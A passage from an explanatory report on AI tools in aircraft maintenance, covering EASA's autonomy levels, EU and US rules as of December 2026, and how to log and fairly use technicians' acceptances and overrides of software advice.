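| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Runs the schedule alone |

A tool that only makes predictions is Level 1A. A tool is Level 1B if it helps someone choose between courses of action, even if the only choice is whether to accept or amend a suggestion. A tool that works at several levels is classified at the highest, and a supplier in doubt should assume the higher level.

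The graph on the invented airline's valve alert screen is Level 1A, but the screen also proposes a test, which makes the whole tool Level 1B. Reserving a spare part automatically would not raise the level as long as a person makes the decision.

Planning software is harder to classify. Lufthansa's AVIATAR, for example, can create work packages automatically. The tool fits Level 1B if a package takes effect only after a planner approves it, and Level 2A if it takes effect unless a planner intervenes. The screens could be identical in both cases, but a package that the planner is too busy to review would take effect only at Level 2A.

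The levels apply only to systems that contain machine learning. An optimiser that follows fixed rules has no level, and neither would the fixed vibration limit on G-WNSR, although people can over-rely on both. The 2024 paper's guidance also covers only models that stay frozen after approval. The paper mentions language models but leaves them for later editions, so it is an incomplete guide to assistants that search manuals.

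EASA includes two maintenance use cases. One sets corrosion inspections according to how an aircraft has been used, and the other detects damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and heat images. By the definitions above, software that only marks possible damage would be Level 1A, and software that also recommends a repair would be Level 1B.

Several of EASA's objectives would change what a technician sees. The software should be able to give "an indication of the level of confidence" in its output. It should also detect when its inputs fall outside the range for which its developer guarantees performance. An alert system could then report that it has no usable data for a valve instead of showing no alert. Developers should involve users' representatives from planning through approval and document this involvement.

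EASA names maintenance engineers among the people who need explanations, which should be understandable, relevant, timely and valid. It expects some explanations to reduce trust, such as those that warn of a malfunction. To override the software, a Level 2A user needs "the ability to cross-check every decision-making and intervene in every action implementation". A planner would therefore need a cancel button and enough time to use it before the software sends the work order.

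EASA's human factors guidance grows with the level. Level 1A relies on existing guidance for interface design, Level 1B adds principles for explanations, and most of the new objectives begin at Level 2. This scaling makes sense if the main danger is software that acts on its own, but in maintenance a Level 1A tool can be just as influential as a higher-level one, because nobody opens a panel when the tool gives no alert. EASA's background on existing human factors rules covers cockpits and air traffic management, but not maintenance tools.

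### Rules, proposals and guidance in December 2026

Everyone who maintains an aircraft must follow the ordinary maintenance rules, with or without AI. The EU's AI Act, a general law that entered into force in August 2024, adds some duties. Most of what regulators have written specifically about AI in aviation is not binding.

| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU and US maintenance rules | Binding on technicians, maintenance organisations and airlines |
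| AI Act: staff knowledge of AI | Binding on organisations that supply or use AI in the EU |
| AI Act: high-risk AI used to manage workers | Law, but its main duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: aviation safety components | Binding on the European Commission when it writes aviation rules |
| EASA's proposed AI specifications | Proposal |
| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Guidance |
| The FAA's AI roadmap | Statement of plans and principles |

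The AI Act applies to aviation mostly indirectly. Under *Article 108*, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes airworthiness rules for AI systems that are safety components. Those requirements include human oversight, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. An amending law of July 2026 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*) added the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. Aviation authorities keep their existing powers.

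It is unclear whether software in a hangar counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines one as a component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. The first part of the definition excludes systems that serve only purposes such as user assistance or efficiency. A supplier could therefore describe an assistant for maintenance manuals as a time-saver to avoid the first part, but the second might still apply if the assistant's failure could endanger people. A tool that looks for cracks has a clearer safety purpose, although it may not be a component of the aircraft.

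Organisations that supply or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, taking into account staff training and the context in which the AI is used. Since the July amendment, an airline no longer has to ensure that its staff have a sufficient level of knowledge. A short course on how AI works might satisfy the law, but it would not give technicians practice with wrong recommendations, which helps them check more carefully.

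EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation on the text, which was meant to prepare for requirements on AI assistance and human-AI teaming. In the *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), EASA scheduled its decision on the specifications and general compliance guidance for 2027. It also planned to consult in 2026 on rule changes for particular fields, with adoption in 2027. These changes would affect maintenance organisations and the EU's main maintenance regulation, among others. EASA expected to replace the plan towards the end of 2026, so these dates may change.

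In June 2026 EASA also proposed a new issue of the concept paper. The draft adds Level 3 and further techniques, including symbolic AI, which works from rules and recorded knowledge (EASA, 2026). This could bring some rule-based planning tools into the guidance. Comments closed on 12 August.

In the United States, the FAA has been less specific. Unlike EASA's roadmap, its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) gives no expected dates for the phases of AI adoption (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). The Air Current highlighted the FAA roadmap's emphasis on treating AI as a tool and not as a human. For maintenance, that leaves responsibility with the people and organisations that use the tool. The newer *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) covers only the department's internal use of AI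 and gives repair stations no instructions.

A US repair station that buys an AI tool has to work from existing rules. These settle some questions, such as whether a technician may follow an AI assistant's answer in place of approved data. They do not specify how many defects an image inspection tool may miss or what its screen should show.

### What the industry and its workers want

Most respondents in the survey by Miller and colleagues wanted to be able to override an AI system. But an override is of limited use to a technician who has to sign for the work and cannot tell when a recommendation is wrong.

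In a broader EASA survey, about two-thirds of the aviation professionals who responded rejected at least one proposed use of AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. Their concerns included liability, privacy and the limits of AI's performance. These respondents may still have welcomed other uses, so the result is not evidence of general opposition.

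Commenting on EASA's draft concept paper, the International Federation of Airworthiness wrote that AI assistance to humans "will surely find application in maintenance as well as design". *AI Trustworthiness in MRO Software*, from the maintenance software vendor Ramco, presents EASA's proposal as a framework that already extends to continuing airworthiness and decision support. EASA's own plan leaves the changes to maintenance rules for a later step, so Ramco's account does not describe airlines' current obligations.

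The group that worked on the proposal included Boeing, Thales, Amazon, the training company CAE and the FAA, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. These members know the technology well, but manufacturers and software suppliers also have an interest in rules that leave responsibility with the user.

Lufthansa keeps its planners responsible for automated work packages, while the founder of AISmartPlan, a supplier, wants to automate maintenance planning fully. Under full automation, an airline could no longer rely on a planner's approval as the safeguard, so it would need much stronger evidence about the software itself.

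### What to record when someone accepts or overrides advice

After an incident, investigators need to know what the software recommended and what its user could see. EASA's objectives call for records that explain the system's behaviour and "its interactions with the end user". The data should be enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. A useful record for the valve alert might look like this.

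| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The recommendation | Software version 4.2 recommended replacing the valve, with 80% confidence |
| The evidence available | Readings from the last 30 flights, the newest two days old |
| What the technician did | Opened the graph, tested the valve and rejected the replacement |
| The reason | "Sensor replaced yesterday" |
| The later finding | The valve worked normally for the next three months |

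The airline should record acceptances as carefully as overrides. If a technician has to type a reason to reject a recommendation but can accept one with a single tap, accepting is easier. Asking the technician to select the main reason with one tap in both cases removes most of that difference.

Logs also need to be kept longer than ordinary maintenance records. EU rules require maintenance organisations to keep detailed maintenance records for three years after release, and US repair stations must keep theirs for two. The faulty repair behind the 1985 Japan Airlines crash had been made seven years earlier, so a log kept only as long as ordinary records would be gone by the time a similar error came to light.

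A manager can also use the same log to see how often each technician disagrees with the software. Suppose two technicians each review 100 recommendations and make every decision correctly. The first handles routine faults and overrides 5 wrong recommendations, while the second handles difficult faults and overrides 20. A ranking by override rate would make the second look four times as uncooperative, although neither made a mistake.

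Fear of discipline could also make technicians accept advice they doubt. If a technician rejects an alert and the valve then fails, the log contains an obvious mistake, whereas accepting a false alarm looks routine even though it costs the airline perhaps $10,000. A technician who wants to avoid blame will therefore accept true and false alerts alike, so a log meant to reveal over-reliance could increase it. Technicians may also leave their doubts out of the log, much as many Australian technicians corrected colleagues' errors without documenting them.

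Existing protections cover only part of this problem. EU law on incident reporting generally protects employees who report an occurrence, or are mentioned in a report, from punishment by their employer, except in cases of wilful misconduct or very serious negligence. This protection may not extend to a click recorded in a software log, because a click is not a report. In the United States, airlines, the FAA and unions can agree programmes that protect voluntary reports, but these also depend on someone making a report.

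Airlines already have a better model in flight data monitoring, in which they analyse recordings from ordinary flights to find safety problems. EU rules require these programmes to be non-punitive and protect the sources of the data. EASA uses flight data monitoring as an example of how an organisation could monitor people's use of AI. An airline could agree similar terms with its technicians before switching on the software. Managers would see totals for each kind of alert, and only a small safety team including technicians' representatives could see names. At a station with two technicians on a shift, even totals can identify people, so the airline should combine figures from several stations.

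The AI Act may discourage some uses of the log. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. From December 2027, an airline that used AI to score technicians from their overrides would face much stricter duties, including telling workers and their representatives beforehand. Planning software that gives difficult jobs to whoever finished similar ones fastest could also be high-risk, but software that only matches jobs to licences probably would not be. The Act exempts systems in use before that date unless their design changes significantly, so some airlines may not face these duties for years.

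Protection should not cover someone who records a test that never took place. In other cases, a detailed log may be a technician's best defence. For G-WNSR, such a log could have shown that two people repeatedly tried to zoom in on the graph and that the program did not respond as they expected.
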